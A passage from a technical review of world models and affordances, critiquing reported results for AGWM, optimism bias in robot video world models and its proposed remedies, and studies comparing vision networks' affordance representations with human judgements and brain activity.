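In MiniHack rollouts, the paper reports that the plain model's error grew by a factor of 73.7 from the first step to the eighth, compared with 5.5 for AGWM. But the plain model's figures are inconsistent, because an error of 17,565 at step eight would make the eight-step average at least 2,196, and the reported average is 1,496. The paper gives no spread for the step figures, so they might come from a single training run. The averages vary too much between runs to show a clear difference between the models, with a standard deviation of 1,117 across three runs of the plain model.

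Error growth is also a poor measure of accuracy. On KeyDungeon, AGWM's error grew 3.9 times and the plain model's only 1.5 times, yet AGWM was more accurate at both the first and last step.

### Why 90% accuracy can mean almost no detection

On Craftax, the plain model detected 2.5% of structure-changing events and AGWM detected 98.6%. The gap was much smaller when Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately each model predicted the next affordances, with the plain model scoring 90.8% and AGWM 99.6%.

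The plain model can do well on one measure and badly on the other because the set of executable actions changes in only about 5 to 15% of steps.

| Detector | Correct over all steps | Events detected |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no change" | 90% | 0% |
| Always answers "change" | 10% | 100% |
| Catches 98 events, with 20 false alarms | 97.8% | 98% |

A model that has learned nothing about when actions become available could still score near 90%. A high detection score isn't enough to show that a model has learned this either, unless false alarms are also rare.

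The comparison between 2.5% and 98.6% is also biased toward AGWM. For the plain model, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on frozen activations. For AGWM, they used its own event classifier, a more flexible network that was trained with the rest of the model and received the graph as an input. Its training loss also weighted missed events five times as heavily as false alarms. With this weighting, the best strategy is to answer "change" whenever the chance of an event is above one in six, instead of one in two. A fairer test would train the same weighted classifier on both models' activations.

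On Crafter, neither the plain model nor AGWM detected any events. A third version, with an event classifier but no graph, detected 24.2% on average, mostly because one run reached 54.5%. These figures and the reported spread are consistent with a test of only 11 events, of which its three runs detected 6, 2 and 0. All three models scored 100% on affordance accuracy, which also suggests that events were very rare in the test.

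### Does the graph help because it tracks changes?

In one experiment on KeyDungeon, Zhang and colleagues replaced AGWM's graph with others at test time.

| Graph | Prediction error (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| No graph (plain model) | 9.19 |
| All zeros | 19.54 |
| Frozen at its initial state | 5.76 |
| Predicted by AGWM | 5.23 |
| True graph | 4.95 |

A frozen graph produced 87% as much improvement as AGWM's own predictions, so updating the graph during the rollout contributed little. This may be because the rollouts are short. If 10% of steps contain an event, about 43% of eight-step rollouts contain none, and in those rollouts a graph that starts out correct stays correct.

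The evidence on new rules is also limited. AGWM detected 90.9% and 100% of events under two sets of new rules in KeyDungeon, and 87.9% in the later tiers of Craftax after training on the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues say that the plain model "collapses" on new rules, but they didn't test that model on them. In another test, AGWM's error grew slightly less with an outdated graph from training (1.17 times) than with the graph it predicted itself (1.34 times).

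Even the gain on KeyDungeon is uncertain. In the main results, the plain model's error is 10.64 and AGWM's is 5.63, but in a test of how much training data each model needs, their errors with all the data were 12.26 and 12.41. On Craftax, the plain model's error barely grows in the main results but grows 51-fold in an appendix. The paper mentions both an earlier and a current architecture, so some results may come from different versions.

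### Is the information missing from a plain model?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plain model's hidden state is too small to store Craftax's prerequisites. This seems unlikely, because 15 milestones need only 15 yes-or-no values and the hidden state has 512 numbers. The model may instead leave them out because storing them does little to reduce its training loss.

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. Its experiments used a DreamerV3-style model whose observations contained several slowly changing variables and a distractor that varied much more. A linear readout could recover the slow variables from the observations with an R² of about 0.85, but they could still be missing from the model's learned representation. A small inventory icon might be lost from the representation in the same way when most of the image is changing.

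The result also depends on which part of the model researchers probe. In the same study, an output network given both the memory h and the description z could get the information from h while z still encoded the distraction. In that case, a probe on z alone would miss information that the model had.

Researchers would have to change a model's information about which actions are available to find out whether the model uses it. *Reading the Room* (2026) does this for a different variable, the "confusion" of a small DreamerV3 model. It finds a direction for confusion in the recurrent state, then removes it, strengthens it, or replaces its value with one from another real state. The same procedure could swap "has the key" for "has no key" and test whether the door stays shut in the model's imagined future.

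### Affordance maps learned from prediction

A model can also learn affordances without a graph or any affordance labels. In *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents*, Scholz, Otte and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict how a simulated vehicle would move. One part turned a view of the immediate surroundings into a short code, and another used this code and the motor command to predict the change in position. The codes came to reflect how the surroundings affected movement, and the vehicle could avoid obstacles in new layouts.

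A follow-up study, *Quick and Accurate Affordance Learning* (Scholz, Bertram and colleagues, 2024), equipped the vehicle with sensors that measured distances in eight directions. With unlimited range, the sensors revealed the vehicle's absolute position, so the model memorised where the obstacles were and did worse in a new layout. With a short range, places next to an obstacle and places next to the outer wall got similar codes, since both block movement in the same way.

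The training data probably helped, because the vehicle moved at random and often ran into obstacles, whereas AGWM's expert recordings likely contain fewer failed attempts. In the 2024 study, the vehicle could also look for informative data itself. When it sought out places where a single model was uncertain, it tended to go into fog, where its sensors were noisy and more training could not reduce the uncertainty. Seeking out places where five models disagreed worked better.

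But these maps don't show which actions are available, because both studies assume that the vehicle can execute every command everywhere and that only the effects differ. The relevant obstacles are also within sensor range, so the model never has to store information about earlier events, such as picking up a key. And with only one vehicle, the studies couldn't test whether the codes depend on its body.

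### From predictions to plans

Zhang and colleagues report no rewards for AGWM, so it is unclear whether an agent trained on its rollouts would act better. In other latent models, good representations don't guarantee good plans. *LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a new model with another in a two-room navigation task. Probes could read the physical state from the new model at least as well as from the other, but the new model was worse at planning.

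*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tests planning by executing the action sequences that planners had considered. Choosing actions by the models' scores worked better than chance on three of four simulated tasks, but it often passed over a successful sequence that the search had already found. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first image succeeded in 23% of episodes when it imagined five steps ahead and 36% when it imagined thirty. Letting it see the real result after each step raised the five-step figure only to 30%. Both papers measure success, so they don't show how many failures came from unavailable actions.

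Some recent systems check preconditions separately, though they work with text instead of images. *VIDEAS* (2026) trains a model to list an action's preconditions, predict its effects, and judge whether each precondition holds in the current state. *CWM* (2026) trains a language model to rank valid actions above invalid ones and tests it on 605 pairs chosen to be hard to tell apart. A planner can use such a check to discard an action before predicting its effects, which AGWM's graph does not do by itself.

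## Do video world models predict failure when an action should fail?

A latent model that has only seen robots unlatch before driving may predict that a latched robot can drive away. World models that generate video can make a similar mistake about physical contact. For example, when a real gripper misses a piece of fruit and closes on air, the generated video can show the fruit rising with the gripper. Researchers increasingly use these models in place of real robots, so in 2026 several groups tested whether the models show failure when an action should fail.

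### From video generator to robot simulator

Most video world models start as general video generators. During training, a program compresses a recorded clip into a list of numbers z and mixes it with random noise ε:

x = (1 − σ) z + σ ε

The noise level σ runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the difference ε − z from the mixture x. To generate a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps until a clip remains.

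For robots, the network also receives the current camera image and the commands the robot is about to carry out. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to feed in the commands. IRASim attaches an encoding of each command to the frame it affects. GE-Sim 2.0 receives maps that mark the gripper's planned pose at the matching place in the image. DreamDojo first learns abstract actions from videos of people and then links them to robot commands. Other models receive only a sentence describing the action.

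In *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each call to the video model turns 16 commands into 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of video. The robot's policy then receives the last generated frame and picks the next 16 commands, so the policy and the model can simulate a whole task without a physical robot.

Engineers use video world models to test policies because real trials are slow and can damage hardware. A separate classifier labels each finished video a success or a failure, and the share of successes estimates the policy's success rate. The same label can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A planner can also generate one video for each candidate sequence of commands and execute the sequence whose video shows the best outcome.

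### Optimism bias and its proposed cause

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use the term *optimism bias* for a model's tendency to predict success when an action should fail. They take a sequence of commands that succeeds, spoil it, and give the spoiled version a⁻ to the world model:

OB = average of Y(v, g) over videos v generated from a⁻

Y is 1 if the video shows the goal g achieved and 0 if it doesn't. The average covers different starting images, goals and ways of spoiling the action, and includes only cases in which a⁻ actually fails. OB ranges from 0, when the model always shows the failure, to 1, when it always shows success. The benchmark reports *failure preservation*, which is 1 − OB as a percentage.

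A little algebra shows what this bias does to a policy test. Suppose a policy really succeeds with probability s, and the model shows every real success correctly but turns a fraction b of the failures into successes. Then

imagined success rate = s + (1 − s) b

At b = 0.5, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time appears to succeed 70% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 90% of the time. The weaker policy's success rate is overestimated more, so the gap between the policies shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in two world models, which overestimated success most for the weakest versions of a policy.

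Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to training data that consist almost entirely of successful demonstrations. If nearly every recording of a gripper above a cup ends with the cup in the air, a model can predict the ending from the first image and largely ignore the commands. They write this as a product:

p(video | image, action) ∝ p_prior(video | image) × p_residual(video | image, action)

Suppose the image alone makes success 95% likely, and the spoiled commands favour failure by four to one. Multiplying these gives a weight of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for success and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for failure, so the model still shows success 83% of the time. Failure would become the more likely prediction only if the commands favoured it by more than 19 to 1.

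### Six ways to spoil an action

*MiraBench* covers 12 model configurations. Six receive numerical commands for the humanoid robot GR-1, and six receive text. The benchmark corrupts the commands in six ways, three for each task.

| Fault | Change to the commands |
|---|---|
| Weak grip | halves the hand commands from 40% of the way through |
| Early release | cuts the hand commands to 2% while the robot carries the object |
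| Slip while carrying | runs the hand ahead of the arm, so it opens too soon |
| Shaking | makes both arms oscillate during contact |
| Tilted wrist | turns the wrists by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees |
| Overshoot | enlarges the left arm's approach by 30% |

Models that take text receive a sentence describing the same fault, such as a robot letting go of an apple before it reaches the crate.

Yang and colleagues scored the 12 configurations with automatic evaluators, which they had first checked against 16,704 human judgements of 906 generated videos.

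| Model | Input | Completes normal tasks (%) | Failure preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | commands | 14 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo, 2B, trained further on GR-1 | commands | 92 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14B | commands | 18 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo, 14B, trained further on GR-1 | commands | 92 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2B | commands | 68 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | commands | 54 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | text | 76 | 30.8 |
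| Wan 2.1 | text | 58 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | text | 92 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | text | 96 | 56.4 |
| WanX | text | 70 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100 | 35.9 |

Further training on GR-1 data made the smaller DreamDojo model (2 billion parameters) much better at showing normal tasks succeed, but its failure preservation fell by more than half. This fits the explanation based on successful demonstrations. The larger model's results fit it less well, because its failure preservation was only 12.8 before the further training and stayed there. The scores seem to be based on about 40 comparisons per model, in which case the smaller model would have gone from 19 preserved failures to 9.

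### What the failure score measures

The automatic evaluator compares late frames of the video generated from the normal commands with the same frames of the video generated from the spoiled commands. If the object is in the same state in both videos for most of these frames, the evaluator counts the pair as biased. Because it doesn't directly apply the formula for optimism bias, its result can differ from the formula's when a model can't do the normal task either.

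| What the model generates | Success after normal commands? | Success after spoiled commands? | OB by the formula | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | yes | no | 0 | failure preserved |
| Success every time | yes | yes | 1 | biased |
| An object that never moves | no | no | 0 | biased |
| An object that dissolves differently each time | no | no | 0 | failure preserved |

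The third row probably describes much of the untuned 14B model's behavior. Its two videos matched in 87% of comparisons, but it completed only 18% of normal tasks, so most of the matching pairs would show two failures. Such a model does not respond to the change in the commands, which is a serious fault in a simulator, but it does not predict success. After further training, most matching pairs show success. If the two tests used similar tasks, the smaller model's optimism bias, calculated with the formula, may have risen from roughly 14% or less to around 70%, a larger change than the published scores suggest.

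The fourth row shows the opposite problem, in which a poor generator scores well because it never produces a recognisable success. Wan 2.1 has the best failure preservation score, 87.2, but in a pilot study people judged only 6.9% of its videos physically plausible. Yang and colleagues warn against taking this model's low rate of bias as a sign of reliability.

That pilot doesn't establish which models are most biased, because its text and table are inconsistent. The text gives Happy Horse a bias rate of 62.1%, but the table gives 35.7%. The text also describes Wan 2.1's rate as lower, though its 50.0% is the highest in the table. In a separate check, the evaluator agreed with human labels 87.8% of the time overall but caught only a third of the biased videos from Happy Horse. That model's score of 56.4 may therefore be too favorable.

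The benchmark also assumes that every spoiled action fails, but a robot might still hold a light object after its grip is halved. One prompt for text models describes a robot that overshoots an object and then corrects its position to grasp it. A video of the robot picking up the object would follow that prompt, but the evaluator could count it as optimism.

### Comparing predictions with real robots

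*WorldOracle* avoids this assumption by comparing each generated video with a recording of what happened when a robot or person carried out the same actions. Its test episodes last about two minutes and contain repeated attempts to pick fruit, hang towels, pour water and pull drawers. In the episodes that people performed or controlled, about 40% of the segments are failed attempts.

One score measures how closely the arm and objects in the generated video follow their real paths. For another, a vision-language model checks whether statements about the real outcome, such as "the gripper is holding the green cup", are also true of the generated video. The table gives both scores for complete episodes on the AgiBot G2 robot.

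| Model | Following the motion | Physical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |
| IRASim | 37.6 | 42.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 29.4 | 38.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 25.3 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 18.1 | 38.0 |

Duan and colleagues conclude from GE-Sim 2.0's results that a model can follow the robot's movement and still get the outcome wrong. In one example, the generated arm followed the real one closely, but the drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open in the generated video. The motion and outcome scores both run from 0 to 100 but are calculated differently, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. The other four models scored higher on outcomes than on motion.

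A stronger comparison is between the motion scores for the arm and for the object. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model scored higher for the arm than for the object. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's path depends on whether the fingers make contact and hold on.

*WorldOracle* does not report a separate outcome score for failed attempts, so it can't show how much of the error comes from models showing success when the attempt failed. Since 40% of segments fail, a model that always showed success would score about 60% if each segment had one statement to check. GE-Sim 2.0 scored about the same, at 60.3, but it may not have done so by always showing success. Errors of every kind build up over two minutes, and its score for the first 30 seconds was 72.5.

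The models had also trained on AgiBot recordings in which about 20% of segments were failed or clumsy attempts. Including some failures in the training data is therefore not enough to make the predictions reliable.

### Training on failures

Failures are hard to collect and label in the real world, but a simulator can produce many of them. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) took successful simulated grasps and changed the gripper's position, its angle or the moment it closed. The simulator recorded where each object went, whether it was pushed, tilted, dropped or held. The resulting dataset has about 62,000 simulated trajectories, of which 13,577 involve failures.

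Before any training on this set, none of five pretrained world models predicted object motion much better than a copy of the first frame did. The copy's average error was 9.38 pixels, and the best model's was 8.40. Two models did worse than the copy.

Zhao and colleagues then trained three of the models on selected segments, nearly half of them from failed attempts. They also added two training signals. One gives extra weight to errors near the object and the point of contact, which fill only a small part of the image. The other trains the network's features to follow the same points on the object's surface from frame to frame. For the Cosmos3 Nano model, the object error fell from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels with the new data alone and to 6.51 with the added signals, a 28.2% reduction overall.

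Part of this gain comes from familiarity with the simulator. In a separate comparison, training only on successful holding reduced the error to 7.70, and replacing half of those examples with failures in which the gripper had closed reduced it further to 7.06. The error fell most on attempts of the same kind as those failures, from 12.78 to 10.48, and rose slightly on successful holding, from 7.09 to 7.33. Because only the mix of examples changed, this comparison is the most direct evidence that a lack of failures in the training data causes some of the errors.

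Another test used pairs of attempts that began from the same image but had different commands. It measured the error in the predicted difference between the two videos. The pretrained model had an error of 7.35, higher than the 6.06 from predicting no difference, while the fully trained model had an error of 4.17.

The method does not help every model. DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, although its predictions of the gripper improved. After training, Cosmos3 Nano reconstructed images from real videos more accurately, but better reconstruction does not show whether it predicted the right outcomes.

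### Matching the effects of actions

A model can also learn from small differences between actions, without anyone labelling successes and failures. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) introduces AFFECT, a method in which a robot plays freely with objects while a program adds random noise to its commands and records exactly how much it added. Over many clips, this noise shows how the scene responds. If stronger pushes tend to move a cube further in the recordings, they should do so in the generated videos too.

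For each clip, the method calculates a number ψ that summarises the noise, such as its sum, and a number φ that summarises the change in the video. It subtracts the expected value of ψ, so that g is positive when the noise is greater than usual and negative when it is smaller. The *action effect* is then

average of g × φ

The training penalises the squared difference between an action's effect in recorded videos and its effect in generated ones. Suppose one extra unit of push moves a real cube 2 cm further but a generated cube only 0.5 cm further. The penalty is proportional to (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25. If the generated cube did not move any further, the penalty would be proportional to 2² = 4. Errors that depend only on the scene, such as a table that is slightly too dark, largely cancel out. The robot never has to repeat an attempt from the same starting position.

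AFFECT raised the correlation between imagined and real policy success from 0.468 to 0.790 for DreamDojo on a real arm, and it improved the correlation in all six combinations of model and robot. The tests used only four versions of a policy and two tasks per robot, with 12 episodes each, so the exact values are uncertain.

A higher correlation also doesn't prove that a model is less optimistic. If the model turns the same fraction b of every policy's failures into successes, and b is below 1, the imagined success rate s + (1 − s)b is a linear function of the real rate s. The correlation would then be perfect even if b were one half. Correlation improves when the model's errors become more consistent across policies, which is enough for choosing the better of two policies but not for knowing how often either one fails.

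The planning results are less open to this objection. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, choosing candidate movements at random succeeded 46.7% of the time. Using DreamDojo's predicted videos to choose them increased success to 60.0%, and AFFECT raised this to 68.3%.

### Aligning whole attempts with recordings

Some failures become visible only later. For example, the gripper's fingers may hide the point of contact, so a missed grasp shows only when the arm rises without the object. Liu and colleagues therefore train their world model on sequences of several clips. They collect a policy's successful and failed attempts, give the model the starting image and commands from each attempt, and have it generate four clips in a row, each starting from the last frame of the one before.

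V-JEPA 2, a frozen video network, then converts the generated and recorded attempts into features that reflect how the scene changes. A second network, the *critic*, receives these features and the commands, and learns to score recorded attempts higher than generated ones. The world model learns to raise the critic's score for its videos, while the usual training on noisy clips preserves their image quality.

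The researchers tested this on 500 simulated attempts, 284 of them successful. A classifier scored the generated video of each attempt, and the ROC-AUC for ranking successes above failures rose from 0.712 to 0.849. Training on the policy's own attempts and the model's own generated frames produced more than half of this gain, raising the score to 0.791 without the critic. The critic produced most of the improvement in locating the object. The average error in the object's position fell from 9.02 to 8.06 pixels without the critic and to 5.47 with it.

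This study's comparison of success rates can reveal optimism that a correlation would miss. The aligned model's estimates were closer to the simulator's actual rates and better correlated with them. The classifier can also add some optimism, since it mistook 24 of 224 failures for successes even on videos from the simulator itself.

The aligned model's better predictions also led to better performance on a real two-armed robot. Reinforcement learning inside the aligned model raised a policy's average success rate over four tasks by 20 percentage points, 12 points more than the same training inside the unaligned model. Each policy had 50 trials per task.

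### Discounting imagined success

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model's mistakes in place and try to stop a policy from learning from them. They train a detector on generated clips for which they also have the real recording. Its target is a score H between 0 and 1 that combines image similarity, depth, motion and image quality, with higher values for clips that depart further from the real one. During reinforcement learning there is no recording to compare with, so the detector estimates H from the clip, the commands and two earlier images. The reward R then becomes

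R′ = (1 − αH) R

With α = 0.3, an imagined success with H = 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1. With α = 1, it earns 0.2.

Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, and the best competing method reached 60.9%. The lead over that method is uncertain because Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group, and one group's result is 66.2% in the text but 61.6% in the table. On a real robot, successes across two tasks rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 trials.

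The detector's target measures how much a clip departs from reality, not whether it shows a false success. A sharp video of a grasp that never happened might differ from the real recording only in a few pixels around the fingers and so get a low H, while a blurred video of a successful grasp could get a high one. The formula also can't correct a false failure, because an attempt that fails in the video but would have succeeded in reality still scores zero.

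| Remedy | What it changes | Main gain | Could the main measure improve while optimism stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures | training examples and signals | object error from 9.07 to 6.51 pixels | yes |
| Matching action effects | response to small changes in commands | correlation with real success from 0.468 to 0.790 | yes |
| Alignment to recorded attempts | behaviour over several clips | ranking of successes above failures from 0.712 to 0.849 | yes, but estimated success rates also became more accurate |
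| Detecting hallucination | reward for imagined success | policy success from 48.7% to 63.7% | yes, the world model is unchanged |

These gains were measured on different tasks and with different metrics, so we can't tell from them which remedy works best. The methods act on different parts of the process, so they could also be combined.

### What skilled demonstrations leave out

Skilled operators choose actions that work, so their recordings don't show when those actions would fail. Suppose engineers film the 45 cm robot only at doorways from 60 to 90 cm wide, and it gets through every time. A model that predicts the robot will fit through a doorway of any width matches these recordings perfectly, and so does one that predicts a collision below 46 cm. More recordings of the same kind can't show which model is right. Similarly, the theorem about afforded actions doesn't establish what an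 agent knows about other actions. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which a hundredfold increase in training video, up to 30,000 hours, brought only limited gains in predicting how objects respond.

Failures are most informative near the limit. If the robot passes at 60 cm and hits the frame at 20 cm, the limit could be anywhere in between. If it passes at 47 cm and hits the frame at 44 cm, the limit is known to within 3 cm. The simulated failures and AFFECT's noise are informative for the same reason, because they change actions that were close to working. A gripper waving far from the cup would also fail, but we would learn little from it about how precise a grasp has to be.

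*MiraBench* corrupts actions at only one level of severity, so it can't show where a model's predictions change from success to failure. Researchers could instead weaken a robot's grip in steps and compare how often the real robot keeps hold of the object at each step with how often the model predicts it will. Franchak and Adolph similarly plotted success against the width of an opening. An optimistic model would keep predicting success after the grip had become too weak for the real robot. A model that generates poor video would do badly even at full grip, so researchers could distinguish it from a cautious model.

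An action-conditioned world model can learn from a clumsy policy's collisions with a doorway, even though the collisions alone don't show that the doorway is too narrow. The model learns what happened after each command, and a planner can use it to test other commands. If the planner finds a sequence that gets the robot through in the model, and the sequence also works in reality, the doorway is wide enough. If the planner finds none, the doorway may be too narrow, provided that the search was thorough and the model is right about commands that no operator has tried.

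## Do vision networks that never act represent affordances?

Many vision networks never act and learn only from still images, sometimes paired with captions. They might still learn that a lake allows swimming or that a mug has a handle to hold, because photographs and captions contain many clues about what people do. To test this, researchers have compared networks with people's judgements and brain activity, and have probed the networks for the parts of objects that people use.

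### Comparing patterns of similarity

*Representational similarity analysis* compares a brain scan with a network layer by checking which images produce similar responses in each. This works even though the numbers in the scan don't correspond one to one with those in the layer. For example, the images might be photographs of an indoor swimming pool, a lake and a tiled corridor. The pool and the lake both allow swimming, but the pool looks more like the corridor. For each pair of photographs, a researcher calculates a distance, which is one minus the correlation between the two patterns of responses. A pattern can be the share of people who chose each action, the activity across a brain region, or the activations in a layer. The distances below are invented.

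| Pair | People's judgements of possible actions | Brain region | Network layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and lake | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Pool and corridor | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lake and corridor | 1.31 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The researcher then ranks the pairs by distance and correlates the rankings. The order of the pairs is the same for the brain region as for people's judgements, so their correlation is 1. In the network layer, the pool and the corridor are the most similar pair, and the correlation with the judgements is 0.5. Three pairs are too few for a real study, but 90 photographs give 4,005 pairs.

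### Six ways of moving through a scene

A team at the University of Amsterdam led by the neuroscientist Iris Groen used this method to study whether a scene allows walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing. Their main paper is *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025). *Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023), an early report on the project, describes the set-up. The team collected 231 photographs of indoor, natural and built outdoor scenes without prominent objects, people or animals. In an online study with 152 participants, about 22 people labelled each photograph for each property, including possible actions, objects and materials.

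People's judgements of the actions varied along three main dimensions: swimming and boating, cycling and driving, and climbing. These judgements correlated only weakly with the other properties, at 0.3 on average, while the other properties correlated with one another at 0.61. A later analysis, *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues, 2024), found that the other properties together explained only about 20% of the variance in the action judgements. A list of a scene's objects and materials therefore leaves out much of what people judge they could do there.

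The team also showed 90 of the photographs to people in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The 2023 report covers 12 people and the 2024 analysis covers 20. In different sessions, participants judged the possible actions, named objects, or did an unrelated task at the centre of the screen. The 2023 report compared the scans with five kinds of judgement. Judgements of actions had the highest correlation with activity in all three brain regions that respond strongly to scenes.

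*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* reports that this match does not depend on the task, or on objects, materials, scene category or other general properties of the scene. The 2024 analysis had concluded that the match does depend on the task, because correlations were higher when people judged actions or objects than when they did the unrelated task.

The choice of photographs may have made affordances stand out. The researchers picked the 90 images to cover the three dimensions of the action judgements, rather than differences in objects or materials. But the networks processed the same images, so the selection can't easily explain why the networks matched the judgements less well than the brain did.

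### How the networks compared

The 2023 report tested three networks trained to classify scenes, using the best-matching layer of each. All three matched the action judgements less well than they matched any other property. The report's title says that affordances are "not" represented in such networks, but the correlations, though low, were statistically significant.

The 2025 paper tested many more networks, trained on object recognition, scene recognition or other visual tasks. Their activations matched affordances less closely than they matched objects. Agreement with people improved when the researchers trained networks directly on affordance labels, or used language embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) centred on affordances. In the preprint, *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, a multimodal model that combined visual features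 with language gave the best match. Still, no model fully accounted for people's judgements.

In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen suggests that people connect what they see to their experience of a physical world, and that AI models can't do this because they "only exist in a computer". The study doesn't establish this explanation, because the networks also differ from people in their architecture, their training data and what they learned to predict. Labels and language improved the match without giving any network a body. A better test of Groen's explanation would compare networks that differ only in whether they learned to act, as Lindsay and colleagues tried to do with their virtual rodent.

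All these results concern networks available by mid-2025. The university names GPT-4 among the models that did worse than people, but OpenAI released it in 2023 and has since replaced it with much stronger models. Networks trained on video might also do better, since video shows people moving through scenes. Zonneveld, Oyarzo and colleagues compared networks with brain responses to natural video, but used clips from another dataset, so their work doesn't show how video-trained networks would do on the Amsterdam photographs.

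### A poor match does not mean missing information

Similarity analysis measures how much a property shapes the whole pattern of activations. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, ten of which respond to water deep enough to swim in, while the other 990 respond to colours, textures and objects. The distances between images will mostly reflect the 990, so the layer will poorly match people's judgements about swimming. A linear probe using only the ten could still identify the swimmable scenes almost perfectly.

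This also makes it hard to interpret the gain from affordance labels. Training on them may have taught the networks something new about scenes or given more weight to information they already had.

*Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception* compares network features with the paths people drew to show how they would move through each scene. People tended to draw similar paths, but the features correlated only weakly with the average paths and with the location of the floor, slightly better with estimated depth, and much better with objects. The weak correlation with floor location shows that it has little influence on which images the network treats as similar. A probe might still find the floor's location in the features, since the floor is usually visible in the image.

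*Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* tested networks whose units are arranged on a simulated sheet of cortex. The networks reproduced the brain's spatial separation of animate from inanimate objects, but not a gradient in another brain region that follows how people act on objects. The networks could still contain this action information in a different arrangement.

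Results also depend on which affordance researchers study. In 2017 Michael Bonner and Russell Epstein found that activity in the occipital place area, a brain region that responds to scenes, reflects where people could walk in indoor scenes. In 2018 they linked this activity to features in the middle layers of a neural network, as Bartnik and colleagues note. Their results may differ from the Amsterdam results because they covered a narrower range of actions and scenes.

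### When the brain responds to affordances

fMRI is too slow to show the order in which the brain processes a scene. For *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), the Amsterdam group therefore recorded people's brain activity with EEG, which tracks electrical changes at the scalp within milliseconds, as they looked at indoor and outdoor scenes. The group used the recordings to calculate the distances between images at each moment and compared them with the action judgements. Information about affordances appeared within 200 milliseconds, and its contribution peaked at different times from those of objects and simple image features.

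To find where these signals came from, the researchers looked for moments when the EEG distances resembled the distances in each fMRI region. The parahippocampal and occipital place areas both contributed to the affordance signal, at different times, but the medial place area did not. The networks matched the early EEG responses well, mainly because both reflected simple image features, but they matched the affordance signal poorly.

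A separate study complicates the distinction between simple features and affordances. Zamboni, Lowndes and colleagues (2026), in *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex*, tested 14 people with fMRI and with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and is about as fast as EEG. They studied the routes out of a scene, not the kinds of movement it allows. Information about the routes appeared after about 110 milliseconds and was strongest in early visual areas, before the specialised scene regions.

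However, the evidence for the early signal weakened when Zamboni and colleagues controlled for simple patterns such as edge orientation. A later signal, at roughly 300 to 390 milliseconds, remained. Some of the early response may therefore reflect edges that happen to occur alongside open routes. A network that matches only early brain responses could detect the same edges without distinguishing routes from other parts of the scene with similar edges.

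### Object parts in DINO

Probing can find information that comparing whole activation patterns would miss. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, propose that understanding an affordance requires both recognising the parts of an object that make an action possible and knowing how an agent would engage with them.

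To test the first ability, they froze six vision networks and trained a linear probe on each to label every part of an image with one of seven affordances. They used 11,800 training images and 14,020 test images from UMD, a dataset of labelled objects. Networks that had ranked higher in an earlier test of 3D understanding produced more accurate labels. Adding estimates of depth and surface direction helped CLIP and SigLIP most, which learned from images and captions. It helped DINOv2 little, probably because its features already contained much of this information. The comparison can't establish that 3D understanding causes the better labels, because it covers only six networks and they also differ in their training data.

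Zhang and colleagues then found that the features of DINOv3, a newer network trained on images without labels, separated handles, rims and blades. CLIP's deeper layers mostly grouped things by category, and the features of SAM, a segmentation network, followed the outlines of objects.

They also took DINOv3's features for a small patch of a mug's handle and searched other images for similar ones. When the images showed only ring-like shapes, with little sign of what they belonged to, the features matched every ring, whatever its material or colour. When whole objects were visible, the features mostly stopped matching rings that were not part of a cup, even though a finger fits through any ring of the right size. In full scenes, the features therefore seem to represent "handle of a cup" more than "something a finger can hook".

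### Verbs in an image generator

For the second ability, Zhang and colleagues studied Flux, which generates images from text. As Flux builds an image, each patch draws information from the words in the prompt, and an *attention weight* determines how much it draws from each word. The weights for one word form a map of the image. For verbs such as "hold" and "support", the weights were highest where a person touches the object.

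To get a map for an existing photograph, they gave Flux Kontext, the image-editing version of Flux, instructions such as "add a hand to hold the knife" and recorded its attention to the verb as it edited. Three other networks that link words to image regions, GroundingDINO, MaskCLIP and EVF-SAM, were much worse at picking out the relevant part from the verb.

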